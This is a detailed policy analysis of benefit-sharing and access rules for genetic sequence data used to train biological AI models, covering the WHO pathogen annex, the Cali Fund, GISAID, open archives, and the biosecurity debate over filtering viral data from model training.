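AI does not appear in the March draft, but a company that sells a protein model trained on viral sequences fits its category of commercial users that make no vaccines, drugs or tests. These users would also sign a contract, pay annually and choose at least one item from the list. A free hosted model for laboratories in developing countries could plausibly count as technical assistance. A university would have lighter duties, chiefly to involve scientists from the laboratories that supplied the data, but would have to tell the WHO if it planned to commercialise its work.

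The draft's rule on purpose suits models less well. All participants could use the sequences "solely" for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. A general protein model is trained on viral proteins along with many others, and its customers may use it to design detergent enzymes. On a strict reading, a developer that had accepted these terms could not include PABS sequences in such a model. The draft's next paragraph makes that reading less certain, because it subjects people who use the data for other purposes to the ordinary law on access and benefit-sharing, which implies that such uses will occur. Negotiators could resolve this in one sentence. Until they do, a careful developer would leave the sequences out, which would make the model worse at the pandemic work PABS is meant to support.

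The annual payment would take account of a company's "use" of PABS data, which nobody can measure reliably inside a trained model. The draft also defines sequence information as "genomic information generated from a pathogen", so a developer that trained only on proteins could dispute whether it had used any. That argument is weak because most viral protein sequences are translated from viral genomes, but a company deciding whether to sign has a strong incentive to make it.

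### Whether users must identify themselves

The March draft would require governments to share but would give users of sequences only a notice. A user could read the notice and download a sequence without contacting the WHO or signing anything. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls this the draft's central failure in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), because the Pandemic Agreement puts access and benefit-sharing "on an equal footing". It reads the draft correctly on sequences, but the rules for physical samples are stricter, since a laboratory that ships one must obtain the recipient's commitment to the terms.

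Developing countries want to close the gap by having database users register and accept a legally binding data access agreement. A 2025 proposal from Malaysia, included in WHO documents, would require this of all users. By July 2026, delegates were open to an agreement that users accept with a click. They still disagreed on whether it should include a promise to share benefits and whether users should have to register. Some regard registration as essential for accountability, while others see it as a barrier to research.

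The European Union, Norway, Japan and Switzerland were among the opponents and argued that registration was technically difficult, according to Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026), in *User identification and Contracts indispensable for PABS says developing countries*. Negotiators asked the databases about this in two days of meetings that July. Representatives of the INSDC archives objected to policing their users. All the databases except GISAID, a registration-only archive for virus data, suggested using AI to search patents, regulatory filings and papers for the identifiers of PABS sequences, but conceded that such searches would be hard. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant claim that the meetings showed no technical obstacle. Their claim is partisan, because they work for Third World Network, which campaigns for registration, and rely on unnamed delegates, but GISAID's use of registration supports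 it.

The databases' alternative, which relies on searching for sequence identifiers, could fail badly. Sett and colleagues examined a patent that Moderna filed in February 2020 on vaccines against the family of viruses that includes the cause of COVID-19. It refers to 176 public sequences from many countries but none from the COVID-19 virus, so software that searched it for that virus's identifiers would have found nothing. They add that the RNA in Moderna's vaccine is only 70% identical to any natural sequence of the virus. That figure makes the vaccine look less traceable than it is, because different RNA sequences can produce the same protein, and the protein the vaccine encodes is almost identical to the virus's own. A regulator who compared proteins would recognise the vaccine's protein at once, but might not recognise one proposed by a biological design model.

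James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to medicines, proposes abandoning tracing. His briefing for negotiators, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love 2026), argues that withholding sequences gives governments little leverage, because companies can get the pathogen elsewhere, and that restrictions slow research. He would instead attach the obligations to the authorisation and sale of pandemic products. A vaccine maker would then owe its share whether or not it had used AI to design the vaccine, and could not avoid it by training a model on sequences from an anonymous source. But governments with large markets would have to write the condition into their own approval rules, and those are mostly the governments that now resist early contracts. The proposal would also not cover developers that sell a model but no vaccine.

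### Two designs for the data

In July the Africa Group and the European Union each presented a design for the whole system. Under the African *Federated Model* (2026), sequences would stay in national or regional repositories and nobody could download them. A user would register once, query the data and receive the result, while the system logged the query under the sequence's identifier. The WHO would keep only an index. AI developers could not copy the sequences into a training file, so they would have to train on them inside the repositories or leave them out. Techniques exist for training on data without moving them, but every repository would need suitable computers and would have to let developers take the resulting weights away.

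The European design, in *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), would let the provider country choose whether to share its sequences openly or with conditions. That respects sovereignty and preserves existing archives. But developers would obtain the open sequences as easily as they do today, and a country's conditions could be undone if a neighbour published the sequence of a nearly identical virus in an open archive. The South Centre rejects a hybrid of open and restricted routes as inconsistent with the agreement. In *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025), it had already criticised an earlier European proposal for not tracing access to sequences.

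Neither side had moved far by November. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the Africa Group asked for a discussion of its model when the ninth round opened. In response to the argument that companies can find sequences anyway, Pakistan said, "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". A company with lawyers may accept this distinction, particularly if it wants a WHO contract as proof that no country will sue, but an anonymous user who needs only the sequence will not. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so the country that runs GenBank and hosts many of the largest AI developers has no part in the decision.

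### GISAID: what access on conditions looks like

Scientists already share pathogen sequences under conditions through GISAID. The archive began in 2008 with influenza, partly because governments and scientists who distrusted open archives wanted credit and some control. It now holds more than 15 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus. Access is free, but users must apply for an account, prove their identity and accept a data access agreement. Sett and colleagues describe the main duty under the agreement as acknowledging, in any publication that uses the data, the scientists who submitted them. Users may not pass the data to people without accounts, and GISAID may not merge its collection into open archives such as the INSDC's, although submitters can deposit their own sequences there too.

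An AI developer could comply with most of the GISAID agreement by registering for an account and crediting the submitters of the flu sequences it trains on, perhaps in a file with several hundred thousand names. It could not publish its training set the way the Arc Institute published OpenGenome2, because that would give the data to people without accounts. Publishing the weights would arguably break the agreement only if the model could reproduce whole GISAID entries.

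GISAID is good evidence that registration can work for millions of sequences and many thousands of users, including during a pandemic. It is much weaker evidence that benefit-sharing can work, because its agreement secures credit for scientists but no vaccines or money for their countries. At the July meetings, GISAID presented a "PABS Access Token" to delegates as a way to meet their demands for traceable access.

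Sett and colleagues argue that vaccine designers need to compare viruses with the whole of viral diversity and with human and structural data, which a closed archive cannot offer. This is a strong objection to making a closed archive the only source, but a weaker one to having it alongside an open archive. A closed archive can also exclude users. In 2023 GISAID suspended the accounts of scientists who had analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to the first COVID-19 cases. It alleged that they had broken its terms, and later restored their accounts. If the WHO relied on registration, it would need an appeal procedure independent of the archive's managers.

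### One model trained on all four

Suppose a French company with annual revenue of $400 million trains a protein model on public sequences from wheat, a microbe from an Atlantic vent, influenza viruses and a shrub from the Brazilian rainforest. It sells access to the model and uses it to develop four products: a patented wheat variety with sales of $50 million, a detergent enzyme, a flu vaccine, and a skin cream with sales of $20 million that contains one of the shrub's natural proteins.

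| Sequences | What the company owes in December 2026 | What it might owe under rules still in negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | Nothing for the sequences; $385,000 if it bred the variety from pool seed | A payment for using sequences |
| Vent microbe | Possibly a report, but no payment | A share of enzyme sales or a similar charge |
| Influenza | Nothing; credit to submitters if the data came from GISAID | An annual payment, and about 20% of vaccine output in a pandemic |
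| Rainforest shrub | $200,000 to Brazil for cream sold under its law | No change |
| Whole company | $400,000 expected, but not required, by the Cali Fund | A different amount if governments change the basis for payment |

The company could pay at most $985,000 today, or about 0.25% of its revenue. Only $585,000 of that is binding, and none of the binding part is owed for the model's training set. The wheat charge comes from the seed contract, and Brazil charges because the cream contains a Brazilian protein. Stacking is therefore mainly a future concern, but a reasonable one, because four bodies are writing rules for the same archive and each could adopt a modest charge without considering the total.

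Decision 16/2 contains two safeguards against this. Paragraph 26 of its annex deals with national laws, and paragraph 27 with the relationship to other international benefit-sharing agreements. In practice, most of the protection comes from the scope rule, which generally keeps data covered by another such agreement out of the Cali Fund's mechanism.

The scope rule doesn't change the expected $400,000 for this company, because the levy falls on the whole company even if the wheat, vent and flu data drop out and only the shrub remains. The rule would help a seed company that used only wheat data, perhaps too much. The Plant Treaty covers wheat, but its 2006 contract charges for seed. If wheat sequences count as covered by the treaty, the seed company owes the Cali Fund nothing for them, and owes the treaty's own fund nothing unless it takes seed.

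The other agreements have their own safeguards, which fit together no better. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a specialised agreement such as the Plant Treaty replaces the Protocol only for the resources it covers and only for its own purpose. This rule is easy to apply to seed sent to a breeder, but harder to apply to a protein model trained on wheat, which is equally useful to bakers and drug companies. Under the PABS draft, a company that honours its WHO contract faces no further benefit-sharing measures on "matters covered by such contracts". The flu vaccine is probably covered, but a levy on total revenue would include the vaccine's revenue without being about the vaccine, and the draft has no rule for deducting it. Under the president's draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity talks in Yerevan, the approach does not affect any party's rights and obligations under existing international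 agreements, so a payment to the Cali Fund need not count under any of them.

Sett and colleagues propose designing the rules around the user. They argue that if governments were starting from scratch, a natural choice would be a single global fund that collected payment for any use of sequence data and distributed the money through four channels, one for each agreement. The French company would then make one payment instead of having to sort its data by treaty, which it could not do. At a minimum, the four bodies could adopt the same trigger for payment, which would also make sorting unnecessary. Their best argument is that separate rules would reward a company for averaging many natural enzymes into a new one, or having an AI model design it, because the result belongs to no single treaty. Several of these scientists work for institutions that hold sequence data or biological collections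 and would benefit from simpler rules, but the argument does not depend on that.

Such a fund would need the consent of four sets of members with different interests, and would have to combine a voluntary payment with binding contracts. Strobeyko's 2026 article *When science meets sovereignty*, which reviews 14 national laws, proposes a less ambitious system. Sequences would stay easy to obtain, obligations would apply when somebody later publishes, patents or sells, and each regime would recognise the others' certificates of compliance. The French company could then show its Cali Fund certificate to the other bodies and ask for a reduction. This is more realistic because each body keeps its own rules, but the Cali Fund would first have to start issuing certificates.

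Mutual recognition would also be easier for money than for medicines. Governments could agree that a company's $400,000 payment to the Cali Fund reduces its annual payment to the WHO, but they could not sensibly let it reduce the company's vaccine share. If the company's factory made 10 million doses a month during a flu pandemic, the WHO's target would be 2 million of them, and Indonesia would need those doses. It told the November meeting that no country wants its response to depend on charity.

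## What benefit-sharing would change in open sequence databases

Negotiators on the WHO's pathogen system disagree about whether people who download sequences should have to identify themselves, and governments are having much the same argument about the general archives. Users of the archives don't have to say who they are, which is an obstacle to charging for sequence data, whether for the Cali Fund, the Plant Treaty or a single country.

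### How the archives work

Scientists must register to deposit a sequence in an INSDC archive, but anyone can download one without an account, a fee or a contract. This open access goes back to the Bermuda Principles of 1996, in which genome scientists agreed to publish DNA sequences quickly and let anyone use them. *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing* (Raposo, Faggionato and colleagues, 2026) defines open access as anonymous, free of charge, reusable and machine-readable.

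INSDC records carry no licence of their own. A licence is a permission under copyright law, and some countries, including the United States and Australia, do not allow one on a natural DNA sequence, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Study on tools and models, such as databases* (2026). A developer therefore has no licence terms to check, but the archives' terms of use warn that data owners or third parties may still assert conditions, including benefit-sharing conditions.

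Most GenBank traffic is automated. Each month, GenBank sends about 1.3 terabytes through its website and about 53 terabytes to programs that request records or copy whole files, so people browsing the website account for roughly 2% of the volume. A full copy is also easy to keep, because GenBank's 53 trillion DNA letters would take up about 13 terabytes at two bits each, which fits on a single large hard disk.

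Model training depends on this kind of access. At one minute per item, checking the terms of the 128,000 genomes used to train Evo 2 would take one person about a year, and checking the 2.8 billion proteins used to train ESMC would take about 23,000 years.

Many developers never visit the archives. Estimates of the number of biological databases range from 2,000 to 7,000, and many of these republish INSDC data in a more useful form. More than 95% of the data in UniProt's main protein collection comes from the INSDC. Raposo and colleagues trace data from the European archive to MGnify, which turns raw environmental sequences into proteins, then to Biohub's ESM Atlas, and from there to a search tool for protein structures. A list of the European archive's users would include MGnify but might not include Biohub.

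### What governments asked of the databases

Paragraph 10 of the annex to decision 16/2 contains five expectations. Operators had met some of them long before governments wrote them down.

| What governments asked for | What operators have done |
|---|---|
| (a) Tell users about the multilateral mechanism and possible payments | Raposo and colleagues published model wording in June 2026 |
| (b) Remind submitters to obey access and benefit-sharing law | The same model wording covers this |
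| (c) Require the country of origin where known, and details of associated traditional knowledge where appropriate | Since March 2023 the INSDC has required the place and date of collection for new environmental sequences |
| (d) Keep access open while considering several sets of data principles | The large archives are open; they have done least about the indigenous data principles |
| (e) Ask submitters to confirm that no restriction prohibits sharing | The European archive uses one checkbox, when a submitter opens an account |

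The notice in (a) is the simplest change, but twenty months after the Cali conference Raposo and colleagues were still recommending that databases add it to their terms of use. Database managers at a March 2025 workshop were willing to cooperate. The likely obstacle is that many of the smaller databases have only one or two staff and no lawyer. A notice on a web page also does little to inform users whose programs copy the files without opening the page.

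The rule on place of collection has had a measurable effect. Of the 56.9 million sequences the INSDC received over the past five years, 46% have a location, compared with 17% of all its sequences. The five years include a period before the rule took effect, so the current rate is probably higher. But the improvement is limited to the archives. When Raposo and colleagues checked 18 databases that hold wild, non-human data, only five had a visible field for the place of collection. None of the 13 that mainly collect proteins, metabolites or pathways had one, and protein models are trained on databases of this kind. Raposo and colleagues also consider it unfeasible to fill in the old records.

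Raposo and colleagues also count AI models among the databases that paragraph 10 covers. This reading is broader than the paragraph's wording supports, and they concede that governments need to specify which resources they meant.

In paragraph 11, member governments expect those among them that fund, sponsor or host databases to make sure that operators carry out paragraph 10. In paragraph 12, they invite non-members, chiefly the United States, to do the same. Britain hosts the European archive and Japan hosts its own, so both governments could act. But the US government pays for all of GenBank and part of the other two, and all three hold the same records. If Japan made its users register, they could get the same sequence from GenBank without registering.

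### The commissioned study

In CBD decision 16/2, governments also agreed to explore ways of making sequence data available "in a transparent and accountable manner to all Parties", and asked for a study, which the Secretariat issued in June 2026. The study team read the written views of governments and organisations, interviewed about 40 people, and ran two surveys from December 2025, which drew 152 replies from academics and nine from companies. The team assessed 18 proposals and concluded that small changes to existing databases have more advantages than new databases.

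The evidence is thin in places. The team had seven months, worked only in English and had no outside peer review. Asia has 59% of the world's people but supplied 8% of the interviewees, or about three, while Europe has 9% and supplied 36%. Six of the nine companies were in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only three named their sector, and none of those was in AI. The study team says that nine replies cannot represent the private sector. The company figures below are therefore useful mainly as a sign that some firms do not object to measures that scientists expect them to oppose.

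Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Developing countries call for peer review of flawed study on database accountability*, called the study flawed and incomplete and alleged potential conflicts of interest. His employer, Third World Network, wants tighter control of the databases, but many developing countries also asked in Nairobi that August for a peer review before anyone based policy on the study. Whatever one thinks of its conclusions, that was a fair request, because the study had so much influence over the options.

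### A new United Nations database

Some governments and organisations proposed that a neutral body, perhaps the Convention's secretariat, build a database that offers everything the existing ones do. It could have benefit-sharing rules from the start, and countries that distrust archives in rich countries might deposit more data in it.

The main difficulty is cost. The INSDC costs about $50 million a year to run, excluding buildings and machines, while the secretariat's entire proposed 2026 budget for the Convention and its two protocols is $45.8 million. The $50 million estimate comes from the DSI Scientific Network, a group of scientists who favour open access, but it is plausible because the Japanese archive alone costs about $7 million and China's national centre about $10 million. Duplicating the INSDC, which is already free to use, could take up a large drug company's entire yearly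 contribution to the Cali Fund.

The secretariat also has no experience on this scale. Its information platform on genetically modified organisms published about 60 records on genetic elements in twelve months, while the European archive receives about 12 million sequences a year. And a new database takes time to gain scientists' acceptance. China's gene bank began as an institute's database in 2015 and became a national one in 2019, but journals did not accept it as a reputable place of deposit until 2022.

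Five of the nine companies saw no benefit in a database under the Convention. The larger objection is that a new database would control only its own copy of the sequences. As long as scientists also deposit in GenBank, developers would have no reason to use the new one.

A smaller version would store only "valuable" sequences, such as those from species found in only one country or those linked to traditional knowledge. This is more practical, since it could hold data that its owners do not want in an open archive. But each government would decide what is valuable, and the collection could grow until it cost as much as the large version. The study team suggests that governments or the Cali Fund could pay for it, but the fund is nearly empty.

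### Compulsory registration

Under this proposal, everyone would have to register before viewing or downloading sequences, and governments would receive summaries of who uses the data. GISAID already works this way for virus sequences, though the INSDC has far more users, an estimated 10 to 15 million. Five of the nine companies supported compulsory registration, and seven supported giving governments a summary by sector.

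Many scientists browse the archives before they have a research question, or check whether somebody has already sequenced a species. If registration discourages some from checking, laboratories will pay to sequence the same species twice. School pupils use the archives too, and ORCID, the researcher account system that would be the obvious way to verify identities, does not accept minors and does not cover most company staff. The three archives would also have to share one system of accounts and protect personal data under several countries' privacy laws. Registration also has a benefit unrelated to payment, because it helps keep out hostile automated traffic, which has been a problem for the Japanese archive.

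The study team also sees registration as a way to control AI training. It considers ordinary licences weak protection, because American courts would probably treat training as "fair use", which copyright law permits without the owner's consent. But users can be asked to accept a contract when they register, and fair use is no defence against breaking a contract. The reasoning is sound, but a contract binds only the person who accepts it, so a partner company that received a copy from a registered user would not be bound. Contracts would also not cover existing copies. Arc Institute's OpenGenome2 is already on the internet, and developers that have built their training sets would keep them while newcomers had to accept the new terms.

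A milder version would let people browse anonymously and require accounts only for bulk copying. This would spare students and most biologists from registering, and an account that copied an entire archive would stand out. It still would not identify developers who get the data from MGnify or another developer.

Registration could be useful for the more modest purpose of identifying commercial users. The Cali Fund charges a company for using sequence data at all, so nobody needs to know which sequences it took. If a seed company denied using the data, an account in its name with a thousand downloads would show otherwise. The fund's staff now have to guess which companies to approach, and a list of commercial account holders would help them more than trying to trace sequences. Companies could easily stay off the list, but most large firms would not bother to hide a legal activity.

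Operators could learn a little about users without requiring accounts. Some archives already use website analytics, which show roughly where visitors are and what they click on. But standard analytics tools do not count automated downloads, which make up about 98% of GenBank's traffic and are the part that matters for AI.

### Permit tracking

INSDC records do not show whether the collector had permission. One proposal is to create a separate permit database, where submitters would enter their permit and the accession numbers of the sequences it covers. Another is to add a permit field to the sequence record.

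Some projects already record legal compliance for each sample. The European Reference Genome Atlas, which aims to sequence all of Europe's animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms, records 91 items of information per sample, 14 of them on legal compliance. The Darwin Tree of Life, a similar project for Britain and Ireland, has a single yes-or-no field for this. Both produce the same kind of genome, so the difference reflects the organisers' choices rather than a scientific need.

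Checking the permits would be much harder than collecting them, because they are in many languages and their conditions differ from one country to the next. The study team would leave the checking to national authorities, but a country with many sequenced species and a small environment ministry would have few staff for a large number of permits. The INSDC opposes any duty to verify compliance, though it withdraws data when it learns that somebody uploaded them without the rightful owner's permission.

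Permit tracking would have a narrower use than its supporters suggest. The multilateral mechanism covers only data that providers allow to be public, so a correct permit would nearly always show that the sequence is free to use. Tracking could catch improper uploads, such as the mangrove enzyme's sequence if the Malaysian contract had required secrecy. A field in the record is better for this than a separate database, because a developer's software could drop every record marked as restricted before training. No developer would look up billions of entries on another website.

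### Following use through papers and patents

Governments could look for sequences in what people publish instead of monitoring access to the archive. Software can search papers for accession numbers and report to each country which of its sequences scientists have used and for what. It can do the same with patents, since applications filed under the current international standard must list their sequences in a fixed format. TierraViva AI, one of the three companies that had paid into the Cali Fund by October, sells this kind of analysis and also searches online shops for products.

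The method costs little and requires nothing new from most users, and the study team rates it among the most practical options. Six of the nine companies supported compulsory disclosure of sequence use in papers and patents. However, the method has large gaps because some journals do not require accession numbers and some companies prefer trade secrets to patents. A 2024 treaty would require patent applicants to name the country of origin of the genetic resources behind their inventions, but it was not in force in March 2026, and it makes exceptions for applicants who do not know the country.

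For AI, the search would have to look for collection names, because developers do not list billions of accession numbers. Raposo and colleagues point to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which collects records of where species occur and uses permanent identifiers to track citations of its data. If sequence collections assigned a permanent identifier to each release, a search could find every model whose developer cited one. It would find models from the Arc Institute and Biohub, which already describe their training data, but miss those from companies that do not.

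None of the 18 proposals would require developers to disclose what they trained on. The omission is understandable because governments had asked about databases, but disclosure by developers would be a direct way to find out.

### Labels and control for indigenous data

The CARE principles, which an international group on indigenous data sovereignty developed in 2019, call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics in the use of indigenous peoples' data. Governments asked databases to consider them alongside the FAIR principles, which make data easy to find and reuse, and the TRUST principles for reliable repositories. FAIR and TRUST fit an open archive easily, but a community cannot have authority to control data that anyone may copy without asking.

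Labels are the mildest response. The non-profit Local Contexts offers notices that researchers can attach to a dataset to show that a community has an interest in it. The community can replace a notice with its own label, for example to ask users to give credit or seek permission before commercial use. Each project has a machine-readable code. Eight of the nine companies supported such labels, and most academics in the survey were highly or completely supportive. The system is still small, with about 80 community accounts and 250 customised labels in April 2026.

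A label has no legal force, and it is useful only if it stays attached to the sequence. OpenGenome2 has a single field, which contains the raw letters, so a label on the original record would be lost. Developers could remove labelled records, or ask the community, before they build the training file. Finding those records would take a few lines of code if the archives had a dedicated field for labels.

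A country label does not help a community much either, because a village cannot tell from "Malaysia" that the mud came from its swamp. The study team therefore suggests recording coordinates, but blurring or withholding them for sacred places and endangered species. Six of the nine companies agreed that coordinates should be compulsory.

Some communities want to control who uses their data, so they use managed access. In New Zealand's Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository, the Māori guardians of a dataset decide on each request, and the user signs an agreement for that dataset. The repository holds 100 datasets from 76 projects. It has received 59 requests and granted most of them, refusing mainly researchers who explained too little or would not accept the terms. This is good evidence that consent for each use can work with dozens of requests, but it would not work for an archive with millions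 of users. Even at this small scale, the repository's regular funding does not pay for the guardians' time.

Under the Cali rules, a company that used only the Māori datasets, which have controlled access, would owe the fund nothing and would owe the community whatever their agreement required. A community with a good lawyer may prefer that arrangement, but one without a database, staff or lawyer has little choice except to use the open archives, unless the archives start to offer managed storage. European and Japanese institutes already offer this for human genetic data, and the study team suggests extending those systems.

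### What could detect model training

| Proposal | What it could reveal about a model developer | Once a full copy has left the archive |
|---|---|---|
| New UN database | Who took data from that database | Nothing |
| Compulsory registration | Who copied in bulk, and for which company if they answer truthfully | Nothing about anyone who receives the copy |
| Permit field | Whether a published training set contains restricted records | Still works if the developer kept accession numbers |
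| Search of papers and patents | Which developers name their data | Still works, but only for those developers |
| Indigenous labels | Whether a published training set contains labelled records | Still works if the developer kept labels or accession numbers |

Access controls stop working once a sequence has been copied. The methods that still work after that depend on developers being open about their data. For a closed model, Tu's test of what the model can predict is more informative than any record an archive could keep, although it cannot show where the sequences came from.

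### The argument over control

Third World Network objects to what it calls inequitable data extraction from developing countries. It argues that databases should be accountable to all the Convention's members, which it says is also the way to guarantee access for scientists in developing countries. Ramakrishnan and Rao (2023), in *"Open" Databases Undermine Access and Benefit Sharing*, had made the basic objection to open databases soon after governments chose the multilateral approach.

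Guaranteed access deserves more attention. A panel of experts lists 52 biological databases as globally important, and all but two, both in China, are in the global North. The INSDC depends on money from a government outside the Convention, and its operators set the rules. They have recently opened membership to other institutions, but the entry standards may exclude regions that lack equipment and money. Copies in three countries protect against the loss of any one archive, but they do not give countries such as Kenya or Peru a vote. The study team proposes a standing group of governments, scientists, indigenous peoples and database managers, which would at least let these countries express their views.

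The network's argument about extraction is a weaker reason for registration, because even a complete list of downloads would not show which country's sequences contributed to a product.

Raposo and colleagues want to keep access anonymous, without databases policing users, and collect money later from companies that earn it from the data. Several of the group work for the institutes that run INSDC archives, and another, Amber Scholz, led the earlier study of who uses whose sequences. They add that a country that objects to open publication can forbid it when giving permission to collect samples, and researchers can then decide whether to work there. They also want governments to count open data as a non-monetary benefit, and suggest that the Cali Fund could pay for measuring it.

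Charging commercial users downstream is the better design, because it doesn't restrict research and it collects from those who have money. But provider countries accepted open access in exchange for a share of the proceeds, and there have been almost no proceeds. The databases did not cause this, but their operators are asking governments to trust a charge that large companies ignore. Each year without payments makes controlling access to the databases look more attractive, even to people who know how easily the data would still get out.

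### Whether benefit-sharing has already harmed open data

Scientists often warn that new duties would reduce deposits. The study team expects that researchers unsure of their legal position would hesitate to enter a permit and might not upload their data at all. These predictions are reasonable, but neither the study team nor Raposo and colleagues report how many datasets were withheld or delayed because of benefit-sharing rules.

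Some data seem to stay out of public databases. Raposo and colleagues report that some countries' permits and contracts forbid uploading sequences to open databases. Some projects keep their data on local computers indefinitely, for various reasons. The largest known case is Basecamp Research, which keeps its database private partly because of its contracts with communities. However, a company that sells access to its data would probably not have published the data anyway. Short delays before publication are common, mostly because scientists do not want rivals to use their data first.

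The INSDC's 2023 rule requiring submitters to state where a sample was collected is the closest thing to an experiment on adding submission requirements. GenBank has continued to double in size about every 18 months, which suggests scientists will tolerate a little more paperwork. The rule is weak evidence of how they would respond to a permit requirement, because naming a collection site does not expose anyone to a lawsuit.

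Distrust can also keep data out of open databases. The study team notes that some governments hesitate to submit data to current archives, and that a database they considered neutral might receive more. Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples in 2007 shows that a government may withhold them when it sees no return.

A better test would compare the number of new sequences labelled as coming from Brazil, India or Malaysia before and after each country extended its law to sequence data, with similar countries as a control. Changes in research budgets and sequencing prices would blur the result, and India's regulations date only from April 2025, but a large fall would still be visible. Until someone runs this test, the claim that benefit-sharing is damaging open science rests mostly on forecasts by people who run or use the archives. Shortage of money is a better-documented danger, since many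 databases close every year for lack of funds or users.

### Databases after Yerevan

The provisions on rates, certificates and the division of the money in the president's draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity talks in Yerevan add no duties for databases. It is unclear whether governments agreed on anything else about databases before the conference closed. The new working group's task of developing the mechanism further is broad enough to include databases.

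Database operators can act without waiting for it. Adding the model notice to a database's terms of use takes an afternoon, and adding a field for labels or permits takes somewhat longer. Britain, Japan and the European Union could also make the notice and the field conditions of the grants they already pay.

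## Biosecurity limits on biological data and models

Provider countries want to know who copies public sequences so that users will share what they earn from them. Biosecurity specialists, who try to prevent accidental and deliberate epidemics, also want to know who copies a small part of this data. They worry that a biological design model could help someone create a pathogen that spreads more easily, or causes worse disease, than those found in nature.

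The concern that biological models could help someone make a dangerous virus is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin. A model only proposes a sequence, and turning that sequence into a living virus takes a laboratory, materials and skill. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the stakes as high but its own evidence as early. The developers of the *Protein Set Transformer*, a model trained on viruses, judged that it posed little risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect people. They were assessing their own work, but the figure gives their judgment some support.

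### Leaving viruses out of training

The Arc Institute left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes out of Evo 2's training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, farm animals and wheat. For the version of ESM3 whose weights it published, the company EvolutionaryScale removed training data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

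The practice is far from universal. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other models in the ESM family were trained on viral proteins, though these were a small part of the data. Virologists also build models specifically for viruses, such as LucaVirus, introduced in *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*.

No government ordered Arc or EvolutionaryScale to do this. Arc consulted outside biosecurity experts and followed voluntary commitments on AI and protein design. Iraola Iribarren reported in the Euronews article *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* that no universal framework regulated such data and that developers decided for themselves what to exclude.

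The exclusion appears to have worked as Arc intended. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model predicts the excluded genomes poorly. Its scores for mutations in human viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and the viral proteins it generated in tests were effectively random. But Arc did not train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so the tests don't show how much of this weakness the exclusion caused.

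Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The group, which includes staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used the design of ESM-2, an older relative of ESMC, to train models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some models on the full protein collection and others on copies with different sets of viral proteins removed, keeping all other conditions the same.

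| Test | Effect of the filter on viral proteins | Effect on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing amino acids (650 million weights) | Error higher by 0.36 to 0.44 | Change of 0.008 at most |
| Ranking the effects of mutations (3 billion weights) | Correlation with experiments lower by 0.124 | Almost none |
| Predicting which distant amino acids touch (3 billion weights) | Accuracy lower by 2.8 percentage points | Accuracy higher by 0.6 points |

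The error in the first row is −ln *p*, the quantity that training reduces, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct amino acid. An increase of 0.4 means that *p* is typically about a third lower. The second row matters more for biosecurity, because predicting what a mutation does is closer to what a designer would want.

Removing viral proteins from the training data had a larger effect on larger models. Between the smallest size and the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. This is good evidence that a developer can weaken a model on viruses while barely reducing its performance on other proteins.

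The loss varied widely between viral families, however. Most of it came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. Removing viral data made almost no difference for some other families. People with modest resources can also undo the safeguard.

Those results matter for openness because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing model weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

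### Grading new data by hazard

Even if one developer leaves data out of a model, another can still include them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling the most hazardous data before any developer gets them. They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much the data might add to a model's dangerous abilities.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Who would get access |
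|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | Data on the traits of animal viruses, such as jumping between species | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on the traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular use |
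| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, the data would stay in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system to which approved scientists send their programs. Only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers in England and Wales already work this way with patients' records, though not for training large AI models. For the most hazardous data, the operator would not let developers take a finished model's weights out of the system.

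The proposal would cover only new data, so every virus sequence now in GenBank would stay there. It would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing then saves lives. An independent Pathogen Data Board in the United States would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them.

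The evidence for the particular levels is weaker than the evidence that training data matter. The Evo 2 and ESM3 exclusions that Bloomfield and colleagues cite support the general point. But the team assumes that each type of data produces the matching ability in a model, and presents the levels as hypotheses to test. If sequences alone are enough for some predictions, as they seem to be for a few existing models, the levels would need redrawing. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Jaspreet Pannu, who helped write the proposal, also worked on Evo 2, and two other co-authors, Maiwald and Oliver Crook, later took part in the filtering experiment. This overlap does not make the results wrong, but outside groups have yet to test the scheme.

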